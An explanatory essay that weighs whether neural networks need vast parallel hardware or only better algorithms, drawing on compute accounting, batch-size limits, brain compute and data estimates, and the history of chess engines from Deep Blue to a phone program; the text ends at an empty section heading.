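# Do neural networks need vast parallel hardware, or are their algorithms immature?

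## The question, and how compute efficiency is measured

An artificial neural network is a program whose behaviour depends on a large set of adjustable numbers, called parameters. To train the network, a computer feeds it examples, measures its error, and shifts every parameter slightly in the direction that reduces the error, repeating this many thousands of times. The largest networks, such as the language models behind chatbots, have hundreds of billions of parameters or more, and companies train them on tens of thousands of specialised chips working in parallel. Some researchers conclude that intelligence needs computation on something like this scale, while others think the present methods are crude and better ones would need far less.

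Researchers measure compute in floating-point operations (FLOP). Each is one arithmetic operation on decimal numbers, such as an addition or a multiplication, and FLOP/s is the number a machine does per second. Training compute is the total FLOP used to produce a model, and inference compute is the FLOP used to run it afterwards. For language models, most researchers estimate training compute with the rule of thumb C = 6ND, as Schaipp does in *How to Allocate Your Tokens?* (2026), where C is training compute, N is the number of parameters and D is the number of tokens (words or fragments of words) in the training text. The factor is six because each parameter takes part in one multiplication and one addition as a token passes forward through the network, and working out the corrections afterwards takes twice as many operations. In July 2026, Epoch AI, a research institute that tracks computing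 trends, listed xAI's Grok 4 as the largest training run of known size, at about 5 × 10²⁶ FLOP.

Most of this arithmetic is matrix multiplication, as Erdil and Schneider-Joseph show in *Data movement limits to frontier model training* (2024). A layer multiplies a list of numbers by a grid of weights, and each number in the result is a weighted sum of the inputs. None of these sums depends on any other, so a chip can compute thousands of them at once, for many tokens at a time. Some steps, such as rescaling each number in the list, fit this pattern less well, but the arithmetic they require grows with the length of the list, while the arithmetic for the grid grows with the square of the length. At a typical length of about 10,000, these steps add very little to the total.

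Graphics processors suit such work because their designers built them to repeat one simple calculation for every point on a screen. NVIDIA's datasheet for the H100, a chip that many companies use for training, lists a peak of 1,979 trillion FLOP/s in a common 16-bit number format. That figure applies only when a fixed share of the weights is zero; otherwise the peak is half as high. The H100's clock ticks fewer than two billion times a second, so even at the lower peak the chip does around half a million operations per tick.

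### Total, timing and place

The statement that neural networks need vast parallel hardware combines three claims. The first is that training takes an enormous number of operations. The second is that many of those operations must happen at the same time. The third is that the chips must be in one large cluster with fast links between them. The first claim can be true even if the other two are false.

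The same total amount of computation can take different lengths of time, depending on how much of it can be done in parallel. A single processor can do any parallel computation by working through the independent pieces one after another, though this takes longer. But when each step needs the result of the one before, a million processors finish no sooner than one. Most programs mix parallel and serial work, and Amdahl's law, named after the computer architect Gene Amdahl, gives the maximum speed-up from using more processors. If a fraction s of the work is serial, n processors finish at most 1/(s + (1 − s)/n) times faster than one. If s is 1 percent, the speed-up stays below 100 for any number of processors.

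A training run of 5 × 10²⁶ FLOP would take one H100 about 40,000 years (1.25 × 10¹² seconds) if the chip sustained 4 × 10¹⁴ FLOP/s, about 40 percent of its peak. Meta got 38 to 43 percent when it trained Llama 3.1 on 16,000 H100s, according to a reader's comment under Steven Byrnes's *The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)* (2026). On 100,000 such chips, the same number of operations would take about five months. Epoch AI estimates that Grok 4 itself took 246 million H100-hours, or about 28,000 years on one chip. That estimate implies a faster pace per chip than the one assumed here, and it relies on often vague public statements from xAI.

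This example underestimates how long a single chip would take, because it leaves out the time spent fetching weights. An H100 has 80 gigabytes of memory, and a model with a trillion parameters at two bytes each needs 2,000, so the chip would spend a lot of time fetching weights from elsewhere. An H100 is also already highly parallel. A processor that did one operation per tick, at two billion ticks a second, would need about eight billion years for the same computation.

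So parallel hardware is needed mostly to finish in time. That can decide whether a project happens at all, but the number of chips needed depends on the total computation. If a better method cut that total a thousandfold, 100 chips would finish in the same five months, and one chip would finish in 40 years.

The claim that the chips must be in one place depends instead on the traffic between them. In the most common arrangement, many copies of the model each process a share of the examples, then combine their corrections before the next update. Erdil and Schneider-Joseph calculate that each copy has to receive about two numbers per parameter at every update. For a trillion parameters in a 16-bit format, that is 4 terabytes. Sending this much data over a link of one gigabit per second would take about nine hours, which is why companies put the chips in one building with very fast connections.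 A method that exchanged corrections less often, or compressed them, would weaken the case for a single cluster but wouldn't reduce the total computation.

### How far a run can spread over chips

Training is partly serial, because each update starts from the parameters the previous update produced, and within an update the layers are computed one after another. Suppose a company trains on 10 trillion tokens with a batch size (the number of tokens processed per update) of 10 million. Training then requires a million consecutive updates, each of which can take about eight seconds in a three-month run. With a batch size of 10,000, the same run would require a billion updates of about eight milliseconds each, and most of a large cluster would be idle.

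Larger batches shorten the chain, up to a point, and McCandlish, Kaplan and Amodei (2018), in *An Empirical Model of Large-Batch Training*, worked out roughly where the point lies. An update follows the gradient, the direction of change in the parameters that reduces the error fastest. The computer estimates the gradient by averaging over the examples in the batch. When the batch is small the estimate is mostly noise, and one update on a doubled batch does almost as much good as two updates on the original one. When the batch is very large the estimate is already close to exact, so extra examples add almost nothing. Their formula for the trade-off is

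(S/S_min − 1)(E/E_min − 1) = 1

where S is the number of updates and E the number of examples it takes to reach a given level of performance, and S_min and E_min are the lowest values that each could have. The critical batch size is E_min/S_min. A run at that size takes twice the minimum number of updates and twice the minimum number of examples. At ten times that size it takes only 1.1 times the minimum updates but 11 times the minimum examples, and compute rises in step with the examples. Beyond the critical size, in other words, a company can still buy a little time with more chips, at a terrible price.

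The critical batch size depends on the task. McCandlish and colleagues measured an average of about 200 images for MNIST, a collection of handwritten digits, and 15,000 for ImageNet, a much larger collection of photographs. For a small language model it was 100,000 tokens, and for the one-against-one version of the video game Dota it was 3 million frames. The critical size typically grew tenfold or more within a single run as the model improved. They also found that the gradient noise in the full version of Dota was roughly a thousand times that of simple Atari games, though training did not take a thousand times as many updates. They suggested that much of the extra compute stronger models need might be compute that can be used in parallel. The growth in batch sizes since 2018 fits this suggestion, which was then a guess based on comparing games.

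Later researchers have kept the idea but criticized the formula. Schaipp points out that, taken literally, it makes a batch of one example the most efficient choice, whereas with AdamW, the standard update rule for language models, the best batch size grows with the amount of training data. In his fit, 100 times more data calls for a batch about 14 times larger and about 7 times more updates, so more work can be done in parallel, but training also takes more sequential steps. Merrill and colleagues (2025), in *Critical Batch Size Revisited*, object that estimating the critical batch size from gradient noise requires strong assumptions.

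The limit also depends partly on the algorithm. In *SOAP, Muon, and Beyond*, Khona, Vavre and colleagues (2026) compared AdamW with two newer update rules, Muon and SOAP, on models of up to 72 billion parameters. AdamW adjusts each weight separately, while the newer rules account for relationships among the weights in a layer's grid. AdamW's performance deteriorated past the critical batch size, while Muon and SOAP maintained theirs with batches of up to 100 million tokens. In this case, a better algorithm makes more parallel hardware usable, so it is hard to treat algorithms and hardware as rival explanations.

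At some size, the chain of sequential steps and the traffic between chips must still limit training runs. For a three-month run with 2024 technology, Erdil and Schneider-Joseph calculated that chips would start to sit idle above about 10²⁸ FLOP, twenty times the Grok 4 figure, and that no number of chips could finish a run much above 10³¹ FLOP. Their model is theoretical, since a test would take millions of chips. Bigger batches, fewer and wider layers, or a longer deadline would raise both limits.

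### Compute-equivalent gain

Whether algorithms are immature depends on how much compute better ones would save, which is usually measured by the compute-equivalent gain. *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* (Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues, 2025) defines this gain as a function f(C), where the new method with compute C/f(C) matches the performance of the old method with compute C. For example, an innovation that halves the compute needed for a given error has a gain of 2 (Ho and colleagues, *Algorithmic progress in language models*, 2024). Effective compute is training compute multiplied by the gain since some base year. If methods are ten times as efficient as they were in the base year, a run of 10²⁵ FLOP counts as 10²⁶ FLOP of effective compute.

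The gain can depend on the size of the run, because some improvements save a larger factor of compute in large runs than in small ones. A multiplier therefore means little without the run size it refers to. It can also depend on which method the comparison starts from. Davidson and colleagues (2023) started from the new method in *AI capabilities can be significantly improved without expensive retraining*, a study of techniques that developers apply after the main training run. They took the performance the new method reached with compute C, estimated the compute C′ that the old method would need to match it, and divided C′ by C. If the gain is constant, this procedure gives the same result as the definition of Gundlach and colleagues. If the gain grows with scale, starting from the new method at a given C produces a larger number than starting from the old method at the same C, because the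 old method's run is then larger.

Gains from separate improvements also don't multiply neatly. Gundlach and colleagues measured a combined 7.9-fold gain for a package of improvements over an older kind of network, but the product of the gains they had measured one at a time was 21.7. Multiplying published gains together is therefore likely to overestimate progress.

There is also the matter of what belongs to the method. Algorithmic progress in the strict sense covers better architectures, update rules and training recipes, with the data held fixed. But cleaner or better-chosen training text cuts the compute needed for a given skill too, and Anson Ho of Epoch AI (2026) thinks that much of what he and others had called algorithmic progress was really this. Software progress is the name for the two together. (His reading of the literature is that it cuts the compute for a given capability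 several times over each year, with very wide error bars.)

The measure doesn't capture some improvements. Keeping the chips busier reduces cost and waiting time but doesn't change the FLOP count. Other changes let a model do things that the old method might not have managed with any amount of compute, in which case there is no ratio to calculate.

### Two schools of thought

Byrnes, an AI safety researcher, describes an old disagreement about how much more efficient machine learning algorithms could become. One side thinks that when people try to do something in machine learning, they very soon do it almost as efficiently as the data and hardware of the day allow. The other side thinks that many improvements remain, which together would raise efficiency by orders of magnitude but take many thousands of person-years to find.

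Byrnes loosely associates the near-ceiling view with Paul Christiano, an AI alignment researcher. Christiano wrote in 2018 that 20 good graduate students from 1990, given the hardware, software tools and data of 2017 and a big budget, could plausibly come near the state of the art in three years. If he was right, researchers in 1990 mostly lacked machines and data, and with those they would have developed the ideas quickly.

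Byrnes leans the same way, based on the record of language models. He guesses that changes to the core learning algorithm since 2018 have reduced the compute needed by less than a factor of ten, not counting the transformer, the architecture behind nearly all language models, and its proper tuning. The estimate is rough. An earlier version of his post put it at 3 to 5, and he raised it after readers named techniques he had left out. One reader counted more than 40 innovations in the field, compared with the six that Byrnes's main source had tested. Byrnes says that he is no expert on the subject and that the case of language models is not terribly strong evidence either way.

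Byrnes's version of the near-ceiling view exempts paradigm shifts, so whether it is true depends on what counts as a new approach. If the transformer was one, practitioners may have been near the ceiling both before and after it, but if it was just a better way to do the existing task of predicting text, they had missed a large saving in compute until 2017. If "paradigm shift" is defined loosely enough, no discovery could count against the view.

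"Immature algorithms" can mean two different things. One is that today's approach, in which large networks learn from vast amounts of human text, can still be improved a lot. The past rate of improvement is good evidence about that. The other is that some different approach would need far less compute. The record of today's approach is little evidence about that, because a limit on how efficiently a transformer can learn from text would not necessarily apply to other ways of learning.

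Byrnes doubts that today's approach has much room left to improve, but he expects it to be replaced by one that would need very little compute to reach artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI with roughly the full range of human intellectual ability. He reasons that if practitioners always get close to an approach's limits quickly, they would do so with the new one too, and because it would need little hardware, they could test ideas much faster than language-model researchers can. He therefore expects a sudden jump to AI far beyond human ability. Someone who thought that today's approach had plenty of room to improve, and that no approach needing radically less compute could be found, would expect steadier progress and a lasting advantage for whoever owns the most chips. Nobody has built the low-compute system Byrnes has in mind, and the main argument that one is possible starts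 from the human brain.

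## The human brain as a benchmark for compute and data

The human brain runs on about 20 watts and learns from one lifetime of experience. A single H100 draws up to 700 watts, and companies run tens of thousands of them for months to train one model. If the brain is a physical device that processes information, then some method can reach human ability with the brain's energy and data. Intelligence would then not require the extra resources that today's training uses, and the excess would come from the method or from a poor fit between the method and the chips.

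The argument depends on several assumptions that are hard to establish. It assumes that we can estimate how much computation a brain does, and that a digital chip can do equivalent work without enormous overhead. It also assumes that a lifetime is a fair measure of the brain's learning, although evolution had shaped the brain for hundreds of millions of years before any one person was born. Even if all of this holds, the brain proves only that an efficient method exists, not what the method is or how long engineers would need to find it.

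### How much computation a brain does

For *How Much Computational Power Does It Take to Match the Human Brain?* (2020), Joseph Carlsmith consulted more than 30 experts on how many FLOP/s would be enough to do any mental task a brain can. He did this work for Open Philanthropy, a grant-making organisation that wanted the number for its forecasts of advanced AI. His summary, *New Report on How Much Computational Power It Takes to Match the Human Brain* (2020), compares the job to counting the bricks in an old bridge before building a new one. The count shows how many bricks are enough, but the minimum could be far lower.

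The method he trusts most counts signals. Neurons send each other brief electrical pulses, called spikes, across junctions called synapses. The brain has roughly 10¹¹ neurons and 10¹⁴ to 10¹⁵ synapses, and Carlsmith thinks an average neuron fires somewhere between once every ten seconds and once a second. So

(10¹⁴ to 10¹⁵ synapses) × (0.1 to 1 spikes per second) = 10¹³ to 10¹⁵ spikes through synapses per second.

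In a simple model, it takes about one FLOP to work out what a spike does to the neuron that receives it. Carlsmith allows up to 100 in case synapses do something more complicated, which gives a range of 10¹³ to 10¹⁷ FLOP/s. He thinks this range also covers computing whether each neuron fires and, less certainly, the changes in synapses that make up learning. Overall, he thinks 10¹⁵ FLOP/s is more likely than not to be enough, and he gives less than a 10 percent chance that more than 10²¹ is needed.

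Carlsmith's other methods give a much wider range of estimates. One starts with the compute that software uses to partly imitate a part of the brain, then scales it up to the whole brain. The roboticist Hans Moravec estimated that the retina does about 10⁹ calculations per second, which scales to between 10¹² and 10¹⁵ for the whole brain. But Moravec assumed that the retina only detects edges and motion, when it does much more. Neural networks that predict the retina's output more accurately use 10¹³ to 10¹⁴ FLOP/s, which scales to between 10¹⁶ and 10²⁰. Carlsmith gives these higher figures little weight because nobody has shown that the networks need that much compute.

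Another method uses the brain's energy supply to limit how much computation it could be doing. By Landauer's principle, erasing one bit of information at body temperature takes at least about 3 × 10⁻²¹ joules, so the brain's 20 watts allow at most about 7 × 10²¹ erasures per second. If every FLOP erases at least one bit, the brain can't be doing more FLOP/s than that. Carlsmith doesn't consider the method conclusive, but he thinks the true requirement is unlikely to be higher.

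Carlsmith is a philosopher by training, and he warns that the experts he consulted may have leaned towards low estimates. He also assumes that computers have enough memory and can move data in and out of it fast enough, so his figures can't show which actual computers could match a brain. Much of the later dispute is about memory.

### One gaming card, or less

Byrnes (2023), in *Thoughts on hardware / compute requirements for AGI*, uses Carlsmith's main method with lower inputs. He prefers 10¹⁴ synapses to 10¹⁵ because he traces the higher figure to an unexplained number in a talk and to a calculation that assumes every neuron has as many synapses as large cortical neurons do. He also thinks one FLOP per spike is enough, citing a model in which part of a neuron's processing of its inputs amounts to a few ANDs and ORs. These inputs give 10¹³ to 10¹⁴ FLOP/s, and he treats 10¹⁴ as a very conservative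 upper bound.

Byrnes calls it conservative partly because imitating a machine part by part takes far more computation than doing the machine's job directly. A laptop can multiply two numbers orders of magnitude faster than it can simulate every transistor in a pocket calculator multiplying them. He later added the example of the Super Nintendo, a 1990 games console that ran at about 3 megahertz. A perfectly faithful simulation struggled to keep up on a 3-gigahertz PC, while looser versions had played the same games on 25-megahertz PCs in the 1990s. He thinks a programmer who understood the brain's learning method could reduce the computation by perhaps another factor of 100 in this way, though he doesn't justify the number.

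The RTX 4090, a gaming graphics processor (GPU), does 8.3 × 10¹³ FLOP/s. Byrnes estimates a 75 percent chance that one such card is enough to run an AGI at human speed and at the level of the mathematician John von Neumann, once people have known how to build one for a few years and have worked on its efficiency. As for training, he notes that raising a competent 20-year-old engineer takes only about 20 times the computation of one year of the engineer's work. If the same ratio held for an artificial system, one card could train it in 20 years, and a thousand cards could train it in about a week if the learning could be split among them.

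Memory is the weaker part of Byrnes's case. He first guessed that an adult brain stores at most about 10 gigabytes of useful information, roughly what a person would accumulate by permanently storing 100 bits per second for 25 years. A reader then reminded him of Kim Peek, who is said to have memorized some 9,000 books nearly word for word. In 2024 Byrnes raised his limit to 100 gigabytes but kept his headline odds. The card has 24 gigabytes of memory, so it could not hold the information in a brain near the new limit. His biggest worry, though, is that researchers will miss some principle that makes the brain many orders of magnitude more efficient and will make up for it with scale.

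Eliezer Yudkowsky, a researcher known for warning that advanced AI could kill everyone, thinks the minimum is far lower. In a conversation that Byrnes quotes, he guessed that a superintelligence could run a human-equivalent mind on a 286, an Intel processor from 1982. He thought human programmers' progress might level off at "AGI on a home computer from 1995" after a hundred years or perhaps a thousand. Byrnes knows of no written argument for these claims. He doubts that the 16 megabytes of memory a 286 can address would hold enough knowledge. He also finds it plausible, as another critic objects, that a few operations on every pixel of live video would already exceed its speed. Forecasts by 108 people on the site Metaculus in early 2023 had a much higher median, 3 × 10¹⁷ FLOP/s, which is about 3,000 times Byrnes's bound. Nobody has a system on which to test any of these figures.

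### Slow neurons and fast chips

The brain is evidence against the need for vast amounts of energy, but it is hugely parallel. Jerome Feldman and Dana Ballard explained why it has to be in *Connectionist Models and Their Properties* (1982). A neuron needs a few milliseconds to respond to its inputs, yet a person can recognise a face or a word in a few hundred milliseconds, which leaves time for only about 100 steps in a row. Ordinary programs of the day took millions of steps, so the brain must carry out many operations at once in each step. The argument encouraged researchers to build networks of many simple units, and it suggests that whatever method the brain uses for perception can run on parallel hardware.

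A chip doesn't have to be as parallel as the brain, because each of its steps is much faster. At 3 × 10⁹ clock cycles a second, 10¹⁴ operations a second is about 33,000 operations per cycle. A processor that did one operation per cycle would need about nine hours for one second of human thought. Anything like human speed therefore requires a parallel chip, but one would be enough, since the H100 does around half a million operations per cycle. At the top of Carlsmith's range, 10¹⁷ FLOP/s, it would take a hundred or more H100s.

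Some of the brain's bulk may be there to compensate for slow parts. Byrnes thinks the cerebellum, which contains about four fifths of the brain's neurons, is mostly a workaround for the time signals take to travel. If he is right, an electronic brain could do without most of the cerebellum.

Training a network faster than a human learns requires more hardware. Thirty years is about 10⁹ seconds, so a brain working at 10¹⁴ to 10¹⁶ FLOP/s does 10²³ to 10²⁵ FLOP in that time. Doing the same amount of computation in three months would take about 30 to 3,000 H100s running at 40 percent of their peak. Nobody knows whether learning could be compressed this way, because much of what people learn depends on what they learned before.

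### The case that the brain is hard to beat

Jacob Cannell, a programmer who has studied both neuroscience and graphics hardware, draws nearly the opposite lesson from the brain. In *Contra Yudkowsky on AI Doom* (2023), he disputes Yudkowsky's claim that the brain uses about half a million times more energy than physics requires. Yudkowsky had pointed to the thousands of ions that neurons must pump across their membranes to be ready for the next spike. Cannell replies that this compares the brain with simple on-off switches. A synapse carries out an analogue multiplication and addition, which needs far more energy even in principle, and the brain also needs energy to send signals between its parts. He thinks the brain's energy efficiency is close to the best any conventional computer could achieve, and that chip makers are now reaching the same limits.

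Cannell takes a similar view of the brain's software. He thinks evolution found a general learning method several times, that machine learning researchers found much of it in the 1990s, and that ability then depends on the amount of training compute. On this account, humans have an enlarged primate brain and a longer childhood in which to train it. He estimates that a 30-year human "training run" takes 10²³ to 10²⁵ FLOP, and in 2023 he predicted that AGI would need roughly as much training compute as GPT-4, then OpenAI's newest model.

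The Grok 4 training run used about 5 × 10²⁶ FLOP, 50 to 5,000 times Cannell's figure for a human. If operations are the right measure, developers passed the brain's total some time ago, and it is hard to blame their models' remaining weaknesses on a shortage of compute.

Cannell argues that memory traffic matters too. A synapse both stores the strength of a connection and applies it, so the brain has no separate fetching step. A GPU keeps its weights in separate memory and can do 100 to 1,000 operations in the time it takes to fetch one byte. Cannell estimates that a brain makes memory accesses totaling 10²³ to 10²⁵ bytes in 30 years, which he thought was orders of magnitude more than GPT-4's training run made. But by his own ratio, chips that do 5 × 10²⁶ FLOP can fetch between 5 × 10²³ and 5 × 10²⁴ bytes in the same time. That is within his range for the brain, so memory traffic is a weaker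 explanation for the gap in ability than it was in 2023.

One reader who replied to Byrnes applied the memory objection to the gaming card. Connections in the cortex are sparse, with at least 90% of possible local connections absent. GPUs reach their top speed only on full grids of numbers, so the card would have to process about 10¹⁵ entries, most of them zeros, up to 100 times a second. That is 10¹⁷ FLOP/s, a thousand times Byrnes's figure. Skipping the zeros would avoid the extra arithmetic, but the card would then have to fetch about one byte for each operation. That requires 10¹⁴ bytes a second, and one card's memory delivers 10¹², so the job would take about 100 cards. Byrnes reports that Cannell estimated training an AGI would take around 1,000 GPUs, also because of memory.

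Byrnes answers that a programmer has no reason to copy the wiring. The brain may use a thousand synapses to apply one stored fact in a thousand places, whereas a chip can store the fact once and reuse it. He also compares the brain with GPT-3, OpenAI's 2020 language model. A forward and a backward pass through GPT-3 together take about 3 × 10¹¹ FLOP. If a tenth of the cortex handles language and similar concepts at 10¹³ FLOP/s, and a thought lasts 0.3 seconds, the brain uses 3 × 10¹² FLOP per thought, ten times as much. He therefore doubts that the brain has so many synapses in order to save computation. The comparison assumes that one pass through GPT-3 does about as much useful thinking as one human thought. Someone who believes GPT-3 lacks most of what makes people intelligent would reject that assumption.

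Other critics accept Cannell's physics for the sake of argument and ask why energy should matter. One commented on Cannell's post that a superintelligence could build a brain the size of a factory. A machine using a thousand times the brain's power would draw 20 kilowatts. At 10 cents per kilowatt-hour, that electricity costs about $2 an hour, less than the minimum wage in many countries. So the brain could be close to the limit of energy efficiency without that limit constraining AI much.

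Byrnes and Cannell are closer than they sound on whether human-level intelligence needs vast hardware. Byrnes thinks one gaming card is probably enough, and Cannell thought it would take about a thousand. Companies now train on tens of thousands of chips, each far more powerful than a gaming card, so both estimates imply that today's largest clusters are bigger than human-level intelligence requires. The two men disagree much more about whether a better learning method could work with far fewer resources than the brain uses.

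### The data gap

People also learn from far less text than language models do. Dwarkesh Patel, a podcaster who interviews AI researchers, estimates in *The data black hole at the center of AI* (2026) that a person hears and reads about 2,000 words an hour, or roughly 200 million from birth to adulthood. Frontier models train on tens to hundreds of trillions of tokens. Training on 10 trillion tokens uses about 50,000 tokens for each word a person hears or reads by adulthood, and training on 100 trillion uses about 500,000. Patel concludes that much of the recent progress in AI came from more and better data, with little clear improvement in sample efficiency (how little data a learner needs to reach a given skill).

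Patel rejects the objection that evolution did part of the learning, arguing that the genome is too small to hold it. He puts the genome at 3 gigabytes, but its 3 billion letters carry two bits each, or about 0.75 gigabytes in total, and the smaller figure strengthens his argument. A frontier model's parameters take up terabytes. Evolution therefore can't have passed down anything like a trained network, though it may have set the brain's general layout, its learning rules, and the drives that determine what it learns from.

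Such a compact inheritance could still save a lot of data, and prior knowledge clearly matters when people begin a task. Dubey and colleagues (2018) gave people a simple video game and then disguised it, for instance by turning its keys, ladders and monsters into plain blocks. With the main visual cues masked, players took more than 20 minutes to finish instead of less than two. A network that starts from random parameters lacks this prior knowledge even when the game isn't disguised. But people learn most of the knowledge that the disguise made useless, such as what a ladder is for, during their lives, so the experiment is weak evidence of how much evolution supplied.

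Patel also argues that evolution can't explain the gap in learning that comes after the basics, since the model has had its own long preparation by then. Developers of AI models hire hundreds of experts to write examples and marking schemes for each new skill, even though the model has already read trillions of tokens, while a trained programmer doesn't need 100 professors to pick up a new language. A student may try a textbook problem once or twice, but a model in training makes hundreds or thousands of attempts at each one.

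*Human-like Neural Nets by Catapulting*, an essay by the independent writer Gwern Branwen, collects some of the evidence on the other side. In narrow, like-for-like comparisons, he finds that networks learn from small amounts of data about as well as people or animals do. Language models can pick up a new task from a few examples in the prompt, and in one experiment a model learned an unfamiliar language from a book. Models usually lose what they learn this way when the conversation ends. Still, it shows that a network with the right background can learn quickly, and that much of the training it needs goes into acquiring that background.

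Sight can't make up for the missing trillions of tokens, although some people deny the gap because children see as well as hear. Koch and colleagues (2006) estimated from measurements in guinea pigs that the retina sends the brain about 10 million bits a second. Over the 200 million seconds that a child is awake before the age of 12, that comes to about 250 terabytes, compared with 80 terabytes for 40 trillion tokens at two bytes each. But most of what the eye sends is repetitive, and people who are born blind miss nearly all of it and are no less intelligent. Patel adds that deaf people who rely on signing and reading take in far fewer than 200 million words.

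A further possibility is that the brain learns from less because it is bigger. It has perhaps 100 trillion synapses, and Patel puts frontier models at about 5 trillion parameters. Larger networks do learn more from each token. To see how far this goes, he uses the scaling law that Hoffmann and colleagues published in 2022, known as Chinchilla after one of their models. It gives a model's loss (its prediction error) as

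L = E + A/N^0.34 + B/D^0.28

where N is the number of parameters, D the number of training tokens, and E, A and B are constants. A bigger model shrinks only the middle term. When a developer divides compute between N and D in the best way, the middle term is 0.28/0.34, or about 0.82, times the last one. An infinitely large model would remove the middle term, so the last could grow by a factor of 1.82 before the loss was back where it started. That allows D to fall by a factor of 1.82^(1/0.28), which is about 8.5.

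So if the formula holds, size alone would explain less than a factor of ten in a gap of 50,000 or more. Patel infers that humans are on a different scaling curve. The extrapolation is the weak point, because Hoffmann and colleagues fitted their formula to models trained in the usual way, with plenty of fresh text. Nobody knows whether it describes enormous models trained to get the most from very little data.

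### Training on little data with plenty of compute

Recent experiments have begun to test this. In *Pre-training under infinite compute* (2025), Kim, Kotha, Liang and colleagues trained models on 200 million tokens, which happens to be Patel's figure for a childhood, with no limit on compute. Repeating the text many times and enlarging the models helped at first, then made the results worse because the models overfitted. They fixed this by using weight decay, a penalty that pulls parameters towards zero, at about 30 times its usual strength. They also trained several models separately and averaged their predictions. By extrapolating to unlimited compute, they estimated that the combined methods would match their baseline with about a fifth of the data.

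Yang and colleagues (2025) used a method called synthetic bootstrapped pretraining to generate new training text from existing text. They found pairs of related documents in a collection, trained a model to write one document in a pair from the other, and added its output to the training text. On question-answering tests, models of 3 and 6 billion parameters gained up to about 60 percent of the improvement that 20 times more original text would have brought.

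Lee and colleagues (2026) tried to give a network something like an evolved head start. Before any language training, they trained it to predict patterns generated by neural cellular automata, which are grids of cells that change according to a hidden local rule. About 160 million tokens of these patterns made later training on real text 1.4 to 1.6 times faster, and helped more than starting with ten times as many tokens of ordinary web text. The patterns contain no words or facts, so the network must have learned something general, probably how to work out a rule from context. A small head start can therefore help with language, though a factor of 1.6 is tiny compared with the gap it would have to explain.

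Outside language, Hafner, Yan and Lillicrap (2025) trained Dreamer 4 to mine diamonds in the video game Minecraft from 2,500 hours of recorded play. It first learned to predict what the game would show next, then practised inside those predictions without playing the real game. It did better than earlier systems that used 100 times more data. However, Minecraft is far simpler than the real world, and every hour of imagined practice uses compute.

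Most of these methods save data by using more computation on each piece of it, and the brain seems to do the same. If the brain performs 10²³ to 10²⁵ FLOP over a lifetime and encounters 200 million words, it uses 5 × 10¹⁴ to 5 × 10¹⁶ FLOP per word, whereas training a trillion-parameter model takes 6 × 10¹² FLOP per token. The comparison is loose, since much of the brain's computation goes into seeing and moving. Still, it suggests that the brain's ability to learn from less data is poor evidence that a learning method could need little compute. Cannell describes a choice between training a brain-sized model for a single lifetime and, for roughly the same compute, training a model 100 times smaller for much longer. Developers have mostly chosen the smaller model, because text was plentiful and small models are cheaper to run.

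Branwen proposes training networks with trillions of parameters on a small, varied and carefully filtered set of data, using unusually large updates. He expects such a network to perform badly for most of the run and then settle into solutions that generalise as human ones do. He calls the proposal speculative. Training five trillion parameters on ten billion tokens would take 3 × 10²³ FLOP by the 6ND rule, less than a thousandth of the compute used for the Grok 4 run. But the parameters alone would fill the memory of about 125 H100s.

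## Chess: from Deep Blue's custom machine to a phone

In chess, engineers found an efficient method, whereas the brain shows only that one exists. In May 1997 Deep Blue, a machine that IBM built to play chess, beat the world champion, Garry Kasparov, 3.5 to 2.5 in a six-game match. In August 2009 a program on a mobile phone won a tournament against grandmasters while examining about one ten-thousandth as many positions per second as Deep Blue. Better algorithms account for much of the difference, although some of the later ones require a lot of computation in advance.

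### How Deep Blue searched

A chess program tries each legal move, then each reply, and so on, which produces a tree of possible games. At the ends of the branches it scores the positions with a formula called an evaluation function. It then works backwards, assuming that each side picks its best move. A typical position has about 35 legal moves, so looking 12 plies ahead (a ply is one move by one side) leads to 35¹², or about 3 × 10¹⁸, positions. A method called alpha-beta search skips branches that can't affect the choice of move. If the program always tries the best move first, alpha-beta reduces the count to about 2 × 35⁶, or 4 billion.

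Deep Blue's designers, Campbell, Hoane and Hsu (2001), explain in *Deep Blue* that the machine had 30 general-purpose processors, each controlling 16 special chess chips. The processors searched the upper part of the tree, and the 480 chips searched the last few plies and scored the resulting positions. IBM's *Deep Blue*, a short history of the machine, gives its speed as 200 million positions a second. The designers say this was typical of quiet positions, while the average over the longer searches in the match was 126 million. In three minutes, the machine looked about 12 plies ahead along every line and much further along lines full of threats and forced replies.

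Much of this hardware was wasted. Together the chips could have examined about a billion positions a second, but alpha-beta search is hard to split among processors. The result for the first move determines how much of the rest the program can skip, so the other processors often have to wait for it. In a test with 24 chips, the designers measured a speed-up of 18 in quiet positions and only 7 in positions with many forcing moves. They estimated the full machine's efficiency at 8 to 12 percent, so its 480 chips did the work of about 40 to 60.

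IBM also gives Deep Blue's speed as 11.38 billion FLOP/s, but the chess chips examined positions with fixed logic circuits, not floating-point arithmetic. So positions per second is a better measure of Deep Blue's work, though some programs do far more computation per position than others.

### What the phone proved

The phone program was Pocket Fritz 4, which used the HIARCS chess engine. It ran on an HTC Touch HD with a 528-megahertz processor, according to the engine maker HIARCS's page *Mercosur Cup 2009*. Its speed is usually given as about 20,000 positions a second, or some 26,000 clock ticks per position. ChessBase, the program's publisher, reported in *Breakthrough performance by Pocket Fritz 4 in Buenos Aires* (2009) that it won nine games and drew one there.

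That score gave it a performance rating of 2,938 on the Elo scale, on which a 200-point lead predicts a score of about 76 percent. This was higher than any rating Kasparov ever held, but it came from only ten games against much weaker players, and one more draw in place of a win would have lowered the rating by about 100 points. The tournament showed that a phone could play at grandmaster strength, but not that it could beat Deep Blue.

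Better evidence that Deep Blue's hardware was unnecessary comes from *Measuring hardware overhang* (Hippke, 2020). Hippke estimated how well Stockfish, a free program that has long been among the strongest, would play on old computers. He reduced its time per move to match the number of positions an older machine could examine, and concluded that it would reach the level of the 1997 match on a 100-megahertz PC from 1994. The exact year is doubtful because the estimate compares ratings from games between programs with the ratings of human players. Even so, a PC processor of that period had a tiny fraction of Deep Blue's computing power.

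Deep Blue's designers expected better chips to shrink the machine. Hsu (1999), in *IBM's deep blue chess grandmaster chips*, calculated that a redesigned chip could examine about 30 million positions a second, so four of them would nearly equal the machine's average speed in the match. He thought such a chip might let a desktop PC beat the world champion, but ordinary processors were eventually enough.

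The comparison with Deep Blue still makes the software of the 1990s look cruder than it was. IBM's team wanted to win a match and had little reason to use fewer chips. In 1994 ChessGenius, a commercial program running on a PC, beat Kasparov in a faster form of chess. A single fast game is weak evidence, but a fair measure of progress has to include the best PC programs of the time as a baseline, alongside IBM's machine.

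### What replaced the hardware

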